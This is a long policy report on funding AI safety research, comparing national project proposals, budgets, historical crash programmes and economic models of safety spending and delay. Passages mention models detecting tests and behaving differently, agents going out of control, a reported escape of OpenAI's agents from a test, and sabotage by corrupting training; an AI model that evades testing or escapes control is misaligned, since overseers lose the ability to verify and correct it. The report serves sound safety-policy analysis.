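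Belfield's partnership lies somewhere between the two. It is meant to be safer, but he wants the United States and its allies to be the first to gain an economic and strategic advantage from powerful AI, and he would continue to keep the best chips from China. He thinks the allies' involvement would reassure Beijing, since an American president would find it hard to prepare a surprise attack in secret with half a dozen governments watching. That may help a little, but Chinese leaders could just as easily see a coalition of all their main rivals with a monopoly on the best chips as worse than one rival acting alone.

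The table compares the four more detailed proposals.

| Proposal | Trains frontier AI? | Budget | Powers over companies | Access to their models | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Project | No | Open, with a possible $1 billion prize | None proposed | Left open | Left open |
| Sentinel | No, but keeps up with it | DeepMind's £1 billion a year as a yardstick | Advises regulators, later helps to regulate | Voluntary at first, perhaps compulsory later | Some tests secret |
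| Hammond's project | Yes | Several billion dollars | Can compel cooperation and restrict the riskiest training | Companies work on shared models in government data centres | Company plans confidential, some sites top secret |
| Belfield's partnership | Yes | Eventually hundreds of billions of dollars, shared | First claim on the best chips | Trains its own with company partners | Public debate about policy, tight security for models |

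The proposals are vaguer about staff. TBI wants someone like the head of a frontier company in charge, with lawyers, economists and philosophers working alongside the scientists. Hammond would give existing safety organisations a large say in the research, or recruit them to run it. Half of a £1 billion budget would let Sentinel employ 1,000 people at £500,000 a year each, but most governments would find it very hard to pay such salaries.

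### What the researchers would do

Much of the work would be interpretability, which means finding out what goes on inside a model. Hammond describes an early attempt in which OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for all 307,200 neurons (small computing units) in the much older GPT-2. Only about 1,000 of the explanations accounted for at least 80% of what the neuron did, and most of those neurons weren't very interesting. The interesting ones tend to have several functions. The method also needed a stronger model to explain a weaker one, so it can't explain the strongest model. Hammond thought much of this research was slow manual work, so a government could speed it up by hiring more people. That argument is weaker now that AI can do some of the work, and a programme might be better off buying compute.

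Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it behaves. Testing alone can't establish that a powerful system is safe. If a model misbehaves in none of 3,000 independent tests, researchers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about once in 1,000 similar cases. At a million uses a day, that could still mean nearly 1,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model can't tell the two apart, which today's models sometimes can. TBI would keep some tests secret so that developers can't train models to pass them. Hammond would also have researchers deliberately train models to behave badly to learn the warning signs, work he considers too risky for a private company.

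Some researchers want mathematical proofs, called formal guarantees, that a system will stay within certain limits. To prove that an AI controlling a power grid won't cause a blackout, they would need a mathematical description of the grid, a precise definition of a blackout, and a program that checks the proof. The proof would cover only what the description includes. This looks feasible for a grid but much less so for an assistant that talks to millions of people, because nobody can write down a complete description of harm. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with unusual freedom from government procedures, supports this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme.

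Secure computing would be useful even to people who disagree on other questions about AI. It includes data centres that can contain a dangerous model, and chips that report their location or start a large training run only when several parties have approved it. The United States and China would need much of the same technology to verify each other's compliance with an agreement to slow AI development, and many of the methods still need years of work. A public research programme could therefore make AI development easier to slow as well as safer. Companies have little reason to fund this research, because few customers would want a chip that a foreign inspector can switch off.

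Governments can also fund outside researchers through open grants. The largest public example is the Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Money is therefore short, though many of the rejected proposals may have been weak.

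The grants cover a broad range of research. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes explanations and another checks them, both in ordinary language that people can read. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying what an AI should remember or forget, and how rules and incentives could keep it under control. Physicists at Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable.

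The Stanford project also shows why the Salon author's strict separation of safety from capability is difficult. The researchers will test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, developers will have a good reason to adopt the safer design, but they will also have a more capable model.

### What governments pay for now

Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* (September 2026) calls Britain's AISI the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced AI. The British government gave it £240 million in 2025, and its annual budget is about £66 million. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That would raise AISI's annual budget by nearly half if spread over four years, or nearly double it if spread over two.

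This was part of a much larger package. techUK, a trade association that had lobbied for more AISI funding, counts more than £415 million for AI security in *Budget Bytes* (2026). AISI gets less than a third of that. Most of the rest pays for defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. These would be useful even if somebody misused a perfectly obedient AI, but they do little for alignment. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget also included £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go out of control.

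Companies are helping to pay for some of these programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, while the government is spending £100 million on it. Credits cost a company less than their face value, and they make the laboratory dependent on its suppliers. OpenAI also contributed £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million. This funding doesn't prove that the researchers will treat the companies leniently, but a laboratory that has to report on its donors' products is less independent than a fully public one.

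The American centre is far smaller. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte that would authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because he couldn't yet say how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit on how many technical experts it could hire. Funding of $100 million would have exceeded AISI's regular budget, though not approached the scale of the Manhattan Project.

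The centre's small size is hard to explain by a shortage of American government money. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reports that federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research in 278 projects. That is over 500 times the centre's yearly budget, though the comparison is a little unfair because the mission supports many fields of science and the money may be spread over several years.

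The Alignment Project's backers include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes and the Canadian research organisation CIFAR. The European Union has an AI Office and a detailed AI law, so it has more power over companies than Britain does. The €100 billion that its Commission was reportedly considering was for AI research in general, and could easily advance capabilities more than safety.

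### Private money

In July 2026 a private grant exceeded anything these governments had given to a single outside safety project. Resolution, a new nonprofit working on the alignment of superintelligence, describes the award in *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, promised $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute is needed. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called it their biggest grant yet for technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160m commitment* (2026).

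| Recipient | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year, plus a further £120 million | British government |
| Alignment Project | £27 million in total | Governments, companies and charities |
| US testing centre | $10 million a year | US government |
| Resolution | $108 million, plus up to $52 million | Coefficient Giving |
| FAR.AI | Over $30 million promised in 2025 | Mostly charities |
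| AI Safety Fund's latest 11 grantees | Over $5 million in total | Frontier Model Forum's fund |

FAR.AI is a research nonprofit, and its figure comes from *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, announced its grants in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The table leaves out what companies spend on their own safety teams, which is probably more. Karpf saw entry-level jobs at Anthropic advertised at $400,000 a year. At that rate, the 100 employees the company is moving to safety would cost $40 million a year, four times the American centre's budget.

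Private donors can also act faster. Resolution had its grant confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, while Congress has spent longer than that discussing whether to give the American centre an extra $10 million. Resolution will combine mathematical theory with small and medium-sized experiments, and use AI for some of the reasoning. It won't train large models. It pays much more than universities and nonprofits usually do, but can't match the shares that AI companies offer.

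Governments may find it hard to compete with that. Built In Charlotte's *Resolution*, a listing on a jobs site, states that some of Resolution's founders came from AISI's own alignment team. They will keep working in the field, but a public programme that trains experts who then leave needs either better pay or a steady supply of new recruits. It also needs to offer something that private organisations can't, such as classified information or early access to models.

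Resolution expects much more private money soon, from the OpenAI Foundation and from people made rich by Anthropic's public share sale. That would weaken the case for public grants, since donors could fund many of the same researchers more quickly. But donors can't order a company to hand over a model, and they can't clear a scientist to read secret files. Some would also own shares in the companies whose products the researchers were testing, so an alarming result could cost those donors a lot of money.

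## Whether the Manhattan Project and Apollo are good models for safety research

A government can order companies to cooperate and can spend far more than any donor. People who want it to do both for AI safety often cite the Manhattan Project or the Apollo Moon programme. Each achieved something extraordinary in less than a decade, but money was only part of the reason, and AI safety lacks some of the other conditions that helped them succeed.

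### How the crash programmes worked

The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared that Germany was building an atomic bomb. President Roosevelt gave tentative approval in January 1942 and final approval that December. Nobody knew which bomb fuel the country could make in quantity, so the US Army pursued two, building plants to enrich uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and to produce plutonium at Hanford, Washington. A laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs. In 1944 researchers found that their simplest design wouldn't work with plutonium, so they developed a more complex one for it and kept the simple design for uranium. They tested a plutonium bomb in July 1945, and the United States dropped one bomb of each kind on Japan in August.

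The army spent heavily on the Manhattan Project long before it had proof that an atomic bomb would work. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009), a report for Congress, gives an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. By 1946 the project had cost $2.2 billion, about 15 times as much. Few members of Congress knew what they were paying for. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque, and the secretary of war discouraged members from asking questions or visiting the sites.

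Apollo had a public goal and a public budget. Congress funded it in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first person in space, and NASA landed astronauts on the Moon in July 1969. The government was the only customer for both Apollo and the Manhattan Project, so nothing had to be cheap enough to sell. Everybody could also tell when each programme had done its job.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
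|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 |
| Total cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Total cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Average per year in 2008 dollars | $4 billion | $7 billion |
| Share of federal spending in the peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| People at the peak | About 125,000 | About 400,000 |

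The staff numbers are rough estimates that historians often use, and the other figures come from Stine. She dates the Manhattan Project's peak to 1946, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) gives the same 0.4% of GDP for 1944. 1944 is probably right, because 1% of federal spending was about 0.4% of GDP that year but about 0.25% in 1946.

A programme "on the scale of the Manhattan Project" could therefore cost very different sums. Prices have risen by about half since 2008, so an average year of the project would cost about $6 billion today. Spending the same share of GDP as the project did at its peak would cost about $125 billion a year, because the American economy is much larger now. These sums are 600 times and more than 12,000 times the budget of the American AI testing centre.

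Large budgets don't guarantee success. From 1974 to 2008 the US government spent $118 billion (in 2008 dollars) on energy technology, more than it spent on Apollo, and most people consider the results less impressive. Stine points to two differences. The government wanted energy to be varied, cheap and clean, and these aims sometimes conflicted. It also needed private companies and households to buy whatever the researchers produced.

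### Programmes that spread the work more widely

The Manhattan Project was not typical of American wartime research. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), led by the engineer Vannevar Bush, grew out of a proposal that a group of scientists made to Roosevelt in June 1940. It grew to about 1,500 staff but engaged tens of thousands of scientists, mostly through contracts with companies and universities. They developed radar, learned to mass-produce penicillin, found better treatments for malaria and designed a fuse that sets off a shell near its target. OSRD also managed the early atomic research before the army took over. Gross and Sampat (2023) argue in *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects* that this broader effort is a better model for some of today's research problems.

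OSRD helped organise research as well as fund it. In the penicillin programme it passed information between companies without giving away their trade secrets, and in the malaria programme it coordinated tests of thousands of compounds. It often let companies keep the patents on their inventions and took only a free licence for military use. AI companies guard their methods too, so a public safety programme might need similar arrangements. But its licence would have to be broader, because a safety method does the most good if every developer can use it.

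*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) used data on every invention that OSRD funded. It found that the wartime spending helped to create clusters of technology companies across the country, with more high-tech start-ups and jobs, and that these effects lasted until at least the 1970s. A safety programme might likewise leave behind a lasting community of experts. But many of their skills would also be useful for making AI more capable, so the programme could speed up AI development long after it closed. The war was also an unusual time, and *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) warns against generalising too freely from it.

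Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, began in May 2020 and had a budget of about $18 billion by the autumn. The government backed six vaccines of three types and paid for manufacturing before the trials had finished. In July it agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators authorised the vaccine. They authorised Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines in December, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. Two of the six never received authorisation in the United States.

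Pursuing several approaches at once is valuable when nobody can tell in advance which will work. If each of six vaccines had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.7^6). The actual chances were not independent, because all six vaccines trained the immune system to attack the same protein. Alignment research has a similar weakness, because many of its methods depend on people or weaker models judging a stronger model's work. If that turns out to be impossible, those methods could all fail together.

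Advance purchase commitments could help with some kinds of safety technology. Suppose a tamper-proof processor for AI chips would cost $300 million to develop, with a 40% chance of success. A company that cares only about its average return will try only if success would bring in at least $750 million above the cost of manufacturing. Few customers want such a processor now, but a government could promise to buy enough to make the attempt worthwhile, and it would pay nothing if the company failed.

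### How well AI safety fits the model

By 1942 physicists had a good theory of why an atomic bomb should work. They trusted it enough not to test the uranium bomb before the attack on Hiroshima. As The National Interest (2025) points out, the project also drew on decades of basic science and open exchange with allies, especially Britain, so the three years of crash work were only the last stage of a longer effort. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory. They know several ways to make a model behave better, but can't say whether these will still work on a much more capable one.

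Building more capable AI fits the pattern of the Manhattan Project and Apollo better than safety research does. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* argues that the technology race relies on known mathematics and model designs, and that the innovation lies in refining them and getting access to chips. A government that spent $100 billion on chips could therefore be fairly sure of getting a more capable model, but not a safe one. This is a problem for supporters of a crash safety programme, because officials under pressure to show results would be tempted to spend the money on capability.

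Cancer research may be a closer comparison. After the United States began its "War on Cancer" in 1971, Congress pressed the National Institutes of Health to use contracts that specified results and deadlines. Many biomedical researchers thought it was almost impossible to find a cure without first understanding the disease. *Public R&D and social challenges* (Foray, Mowery and Nelson, 2012) describes a continuing struggle between these researchers and members of Congress over the issue. If alignment lacks a basic theory, a deadline would push researchers towards whatever they could finish in time.

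The older programmes also had clear tests of success. The plutonium bomb exploded, and the astronauts came home. In Pfizer's trial, 162 people who had received a placebo fell ill with COVID-19, compared with 8 in the vaccinated group of about the same size, so the vaccine was about 95% effective (1 − 8/162). Safety tests of AI are harder to interpret because a model, unlike a virus, can sometimes detect that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result.

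Some parts of AI safety have usable tests. A government can hire hackers to attack a secure data centre, or ask engineers to break into a tamper-proof chip. It can also plant a flaw in a model and see whether researchers find it, though a method that finds planted flaws may miss natural ones. A crash programme would suit this work much better than it would suit the search for a general solution to alignment.

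Another difficulty is that companies have the best AI models and most of the expertise. No company was trying to build an atomic bomb in 1942, and the army hired the chemical company DuPont to build and run Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls AI the polar opposite of the bomb project, because the US government started and oversaw that project and understood the science. Warp Speed is the better precedent on this point, because its vaccines also came from companies that knew more about them than the government did.

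### Lessons from climate technology

In response to similar calls for a crash programme on climate change, *Technology policy and global warming* (Mowery, Nelson and Martin, 2010) argues that the Manhattan Project and Apollo are poor models. This is mainly because the government developed those technologies for its own use, while clean technologies succeed only if power companies, farmers, drivers and many others around the world adopt them.

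This reason largely carries over. Governments would use some safety methods themselves, but AI companies would have to adopt most of them. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a government would find it much easier to reach them than to change the habits of every driver. It could also legally require them to use a method, though only in its own country.

Mowery and colleagues also point out that the price of fossil fuels leaves out the damage they do, so even a good substitute will sell badly without a carbon tax or similar rule. AI companies likewise would bear only part of the harm from a disaster. OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the activity it monitors. If a public laboratory invented a better method that needed as much extra compute, a careless company could skip it and charge lower prices, so public research can't replace regulation.

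Climate technology improves through decades of use, so Mowery and his co-authors want steady public support rather than a search for one breakthrough. Much ordinary AI safety work improves in the same way, since new models keep appearing and developers learn from their mistakes. But the argument fails for the danger that worries pessimists most, losing control of a superintelligence, because people may then have no chance to improve their methods and try again.

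Another of their lessons is about who should do the work. British medical research did well with many funders and close links to universities and hospitals. Attempts to merge the funders mostly failed, which preserved a variety of approaches. British agricultural research relied more on separate institutes with weaker links to universities and industry, and was much less successful. The two fields differed in other ways, but the comparison counts against putting all of a country's safety research into one national laboratory. Concentrated funding has advantages in an emergency, and Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, treat the choice between concentrating and spreading money as a trade-off. A government could run one secure site for dangerous tests and pay many outside groups to do the rest of the research.

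Established companies can also take over a public programme. This problem arose in US joint research with carmakers and the coal industry, and Mowery and colleagues expect it to push work towards small improvements in existing products. An AI programme that let companies set its agenda would probably pay for the reliability work they already want to do. The early semiconductor industry is a better precedent, because the Pentagon often made contract winners share their know-how with a second supplier. A government could attach the same condition to contracts for safety methods, although companies might then keep their best ideas out of the programme.

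The politics of climate technology apply less well to AI safety. Clean energy threatens the owners of coal mines and oil fields, while most safety methods would work alongside the products that AI companies already sell. The companies would have more reason to resist a programme that favoured a rival way of building AI. But funding could be unstable in both fields. Governments raised energy research budgets when oil prices were high and cut them when prices fell, which discouraged private investment as well. A safety budget that grew after each frightening incident and then shrank would also discourage private investment.

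### Whether a national project would become an arms race

The Manhattan Project began as an effort to build a bomb before Germany did, but it continued after that reason was gone. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left Los Alamos, and he is usually named as the only scientist to leave for that reason. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, wartime secrecy also helped suppress scientists' objections.

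According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, no other country had a serious bomb programme during the war, so the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons into existence sooner. The Soviet Union also stole secrets from the project, which helped it build its own bomb sooner. By the mid-1960s the United States had more than 30,000 nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* cites President Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban Missile Crisis had between a one-in-three and an even chance of leading to nuclear war.

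Supporters of a national AI project can reply that nobody knew this in 1942. The Bulletin agrees that the scientists were right to start, given how little they knew about the German programme. China's AI industry is also real, whereas the German bomb was mostly imaginary. But neither point explains why the Manhattan Project continued after the danger had passed. A government could schedule reviews of whether an AI project was still necessary, though a project with thousands of staff and a valuable product would have powerful defenders.

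This objection applies mainly to a project that builds powerful AI. Its founders might only want to study the model safely, but a later government with other plans would find it just as useful. A safety-only programme would leave that government much less to use. It could still drift from its purpose. In 2025, Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, which shows how easily a government can alter its priorities, though it doesn't prove that the institutes' work changed. A safety-only programme would be harder to convert into one that builds powerful AI if it never owned enough chips to train a frontier model.

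Such a programme could still hasten powerful AI if its safety research also makes models more capable. This risk, known as capability spillover, is less dramatic than an arms race but harder to avoid.

### Whether rivals would sabotage it

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that if one country pursued a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, its rivals would try to stop it. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expected rivals to see such a project as a threat to their survival. They also thought large AI projects were fairly easy to disrupt. Rivals could spy on the project, interfere with training through hackers or insiders, and attack the data centres if nothing else worked. Hendrycks repeated the warning for a wider public in an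 Economist article, which is linked from CAIS's *Dan warns against a Manhattan Project for AI* (2025).

Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction". They hope the threat of sabotage would deter any country from trying to dominate the others, much as nuclear weapons deter nuclear attacks.

Sabotage could be effective without destroying a project. If a rival struck every six months and each attack wiped out three months of work, the project would take twice as long. If each attack wiped out six months, it would never finish. Developers can limit the damage by saving copies of a model during training, but this helps less if a hacker has been quietly corrupting the model for months.

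One reply is that a country could hide the project. A reader of Katzke and Futerman's paper suggested that a few hundred brilliant people and a few thousand chips might be enough, and thought this was about the size of the Manhattan Project. The Manhattan Project was several hundred times larger than that. It was kept secret from most of Congress, but Soviet spies found out about it.

A stronger reply is that rivals might not dare to attack. Bombing an American data centre could start a nuclear war, so until the danger looks extreme, only covert sabotage is a believable threat. Rivals would also struggle to decide when to act, because companies improve their models gradually and the same data centres serve ordinary customers. This reply applies better to private companies than to a national project, because a government that announced a race to superintelligence would remove much of the doubt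 about its aims.

A safety-only programme gives rivals little reason to sabotage it. If it published a reliable way to control AI, Chinese developers could use it too, and China would be safer. But rivals could not easily tell from outside whether a secret laboratory with a huge data centre was studying safety or building a weapon. The programme could reassure them by publishing most of its work, using modest amounts of compute and inviting foreign researchers. It would still have to protect some results, such as new ways to break into other people's systems.

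### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons argued in War on the Rocks in September 2026 that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. One of her examples compares an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with the head of an AI company, who can release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But voters choose the president, whom Congress can impeach, while company heads answer mainly to investors. Gibbons therefore wants oversight and regulation that apply to every company.

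Her other example is "surety", the Pentagon's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. Armed forces guard the weapons and try to prevent unauthorised use, whereas AI companies make money by distributing their products quickly and widely. In War on the Rocks, Gibbons accepts that AI may need the same level of protection if it is as dangerous as some experts claim, but she doubts that this is possible when capable models are already spreading.

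These criticisms apply most directly to a project that builds powerful AI. Government ownership would put an elected leader in charge of one model, which answers part of the complaint about company heads, but it would not contain similar models that companies continued to sell. A safety-only programme avoids most of the problem, but the name "Manhattan Project" could still lead officials to choose secrecy and a single laboratory when they need to spread safety methods as widely as possible.

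The historian Adam Tooze argues more broadly in *Against historic normalization* (2026) that people facing an uncertain future choose historical comparisons that imply a good ending, such as a nuclear arms race that the great powers survived. People who want a safety programme find the Manhattan Project reassuring in a similar way, because its scientists solved a very difficult problem in time. The War on Cancer also began with plenty of money and talent, but more than fifty years later doctors still can't cure many cancers.

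## How much delay and safety spending are worth

A government has to decide how much to spend on AI safety and how long a delay to accept, even though neither is guaranteed to work. Economists and philosophers have tried to answer both questions by putting a value on the lives at stake.

### The value of removing a 1% risk

American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This figure, called the value of a statistical life, reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies it to AI. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person (0.01 × $10 million), more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of income.

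Jones compares this with COVID-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans gave up almost 4% of GDP to reduce that risk, mostly by cutting economic activity. He accepts that this doesn't prove 4% was the right amount.

The $100,000 is what people should pay to remove the risk completely, but research may remove only a little of it. In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and safety, and they should keep spending on safety until another dollar would do them more good as consumption. At that point:

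safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones's cautious guess is 0.01, so 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. A life is worth about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year, so the calculation is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. If research were one-tenth as effective, the result would be 0.18%.

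His full model adds two unknowns: the share of the risk that research could remove at most, and the share of that removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on research. In his main case, he sets both at one-half and assumes that a 1% risk of extinction arrives after ten years. The table gives some of his results.

| Assumptions | Best spending per year, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
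|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk is 0.5% at first | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Research can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| People also value a future generation as large as today's population | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The best level of safety spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or research did too little to reduce it.

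These percentages look much too high, because the working paper seems to count ten years of research but only one year of its cost. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each person about $134,000 at today's income. It would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. With the same inputs and all ten years of cost included, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for a 10% risk, about 8% for a 5% risk, and nothing for a 1% risk. Spending becomes worthwhile only above a risk of about 2.4%. In a survey Jones cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate was higher than that, at 5% or 10% depending on the question.

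The short formula needs the same correction. It gives a total of 0.01 × 1% × $10 million = $1,000 per person, or $100 a year for ten years. For 340 million Americans that is $34 billion a year, which is about 0.1% of GDP and more than 3,000 times the budget of the American AI testing centre. Jones's broader claim that governments spend far too little could therefore still be right. At a 1% risk, the short formula supports some spending but the corrected full model doesn't, because it assumes that even the first few billion dollars achieve very little. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth.

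Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach an even higher figure in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even a risk of about 1%, and they call present underinvestment "colossal". But they assume the payment removes the danger with certainty, so their figure is the most that safety could be worth and is little help in deciding how much to spend on research that may fail.

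### What people lose by waiting

Jones assumes that somebody will develop AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. The patient may want to wait for a better surgeon, but could die in the meantime.

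He considers only the interests of people alive today. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would extend this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it immediately raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x can be as high as 97%. This limit depends heavily on how much superintelligence would extend life. If it added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

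These figures compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom's next model allows people to wait while researchers reduce the danger. Before the launch, an average person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year (m₀ = 0.025), and after a successful launch about 0.07% (m₁ = 0.0007). Another year's wait is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 2.4 percentage points, or somewhat less if the risk is still very high. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, the best delay in years is:

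t = ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)] / r

For example, if the risk starts at 20% and halves every year (r = 0.693), the best delay is ln(0.2 × 0.718 / 0.0243) / 0.693, or about 2.6 years. The table gives more results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
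| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay is best only when the danger is high and research reduces it fairly slowly. If research is very fast, it soon removes most of the danger, and if it achieves almost nothing, there is little reason to wait. The year or two that Amodei wants is about right if research would cut the risk by 90% a year, but too short for most of the serious risks in the table if research is slower.

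The best delay also depends on people's preferences. For a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, it rises from zero to 29 years if people care less about distant years, discounting them by 3% a year. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best delay returns to zero. Bostrom adds that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

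The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Launching at the time the model recommends can indeed be very dangerous. In one version, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people should launch after 8.4 years, when the chance that everyone dies is still about one in five. Many people would refuse that gamble even if it raised their life expectancy, because they care about their children or about humanity continuing. Bostrom says that a full judgement would need to consider other factors, and that his analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy.

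### When a pause would help most

Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they use it widely. Researchers could then study the real system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects very fast progress at first, then diminishing returns.

In one of his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for the five years after that. The first 1.3 years remove 48% of the risk (1 − 0.3^0.3 × 0.75), while the next five remove only 23% of what is left. The best pause is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%.

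He even suggests speeding up the earlier stages of development so that this productive period begins sooner. But developers may then be unable to stop. He prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its own lead, but admits that current leads are only a few months. A company that sped up to pause later would also push its rivals to speed up, and might reach the dangerous stage with no time left to pause.

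The model also assumes that the launch is the only dangerous moment. But studying a superintelligence could be the most dangerous part of the process, because it might escape during the research, much as OpenAI's agents broke out of a test.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. An exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories, and a temporary ban could become permanent. An overhang could also build up, causing a sudden jump in progress when the pause ends. Several of these risks would not apply to a short, agreed halt with inspections, so they are better arguments against a badly designed or badly timed pause than against any pause.

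In a more realistic version of the model, researchers don't fix the length of the pause in advance. They test the system as they improve it, and launch it early if it keeps passing. But Bostrom's hypothetical tests are crude enough that a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes 80% of the time, so passing once is only weak evidence of safety.

### Future generations

If future people count as much as those alive today, a much smaller reduction in extinction risk justifies waiting. Suppose humanity could flourish for a million years after a safe launch. A year's delay would give up about a millionth of that, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by slightly more than one in a million. If only Bostrom's present generation counts, the reduction has to be about 24,000 times as large.

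But humanity could also die out while it waits, for example in a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) therefore examines which arrival date for superintelligence would minimise total existential risk. In an earlier model, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), people should wait to deploy AGI until another year of safety research would reduce the risk from AI by no more than the risk from all other causes during that year.

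Suppose other causes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and the risk from AI starts at 20%. If research halves the AI risk every year, a delay of about seven years gives humanity the best chance of survival, while people who care only about those now alive should prefer 2.6 years. If research reduces the risk by 10% a year, the best delay is about 29 years on the first view and about eight months on the second. The choice between these moral views can therefore matter more than any technical estimate. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, since waiting is never completely safe.

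### Why time and research need each other

Delay and safety research do little good separately, because researchers have to make progress and someone has to apply it before companies launch a dangerous system. The next table starts with an invented 20% risk and shows how much remains after one year and after three.

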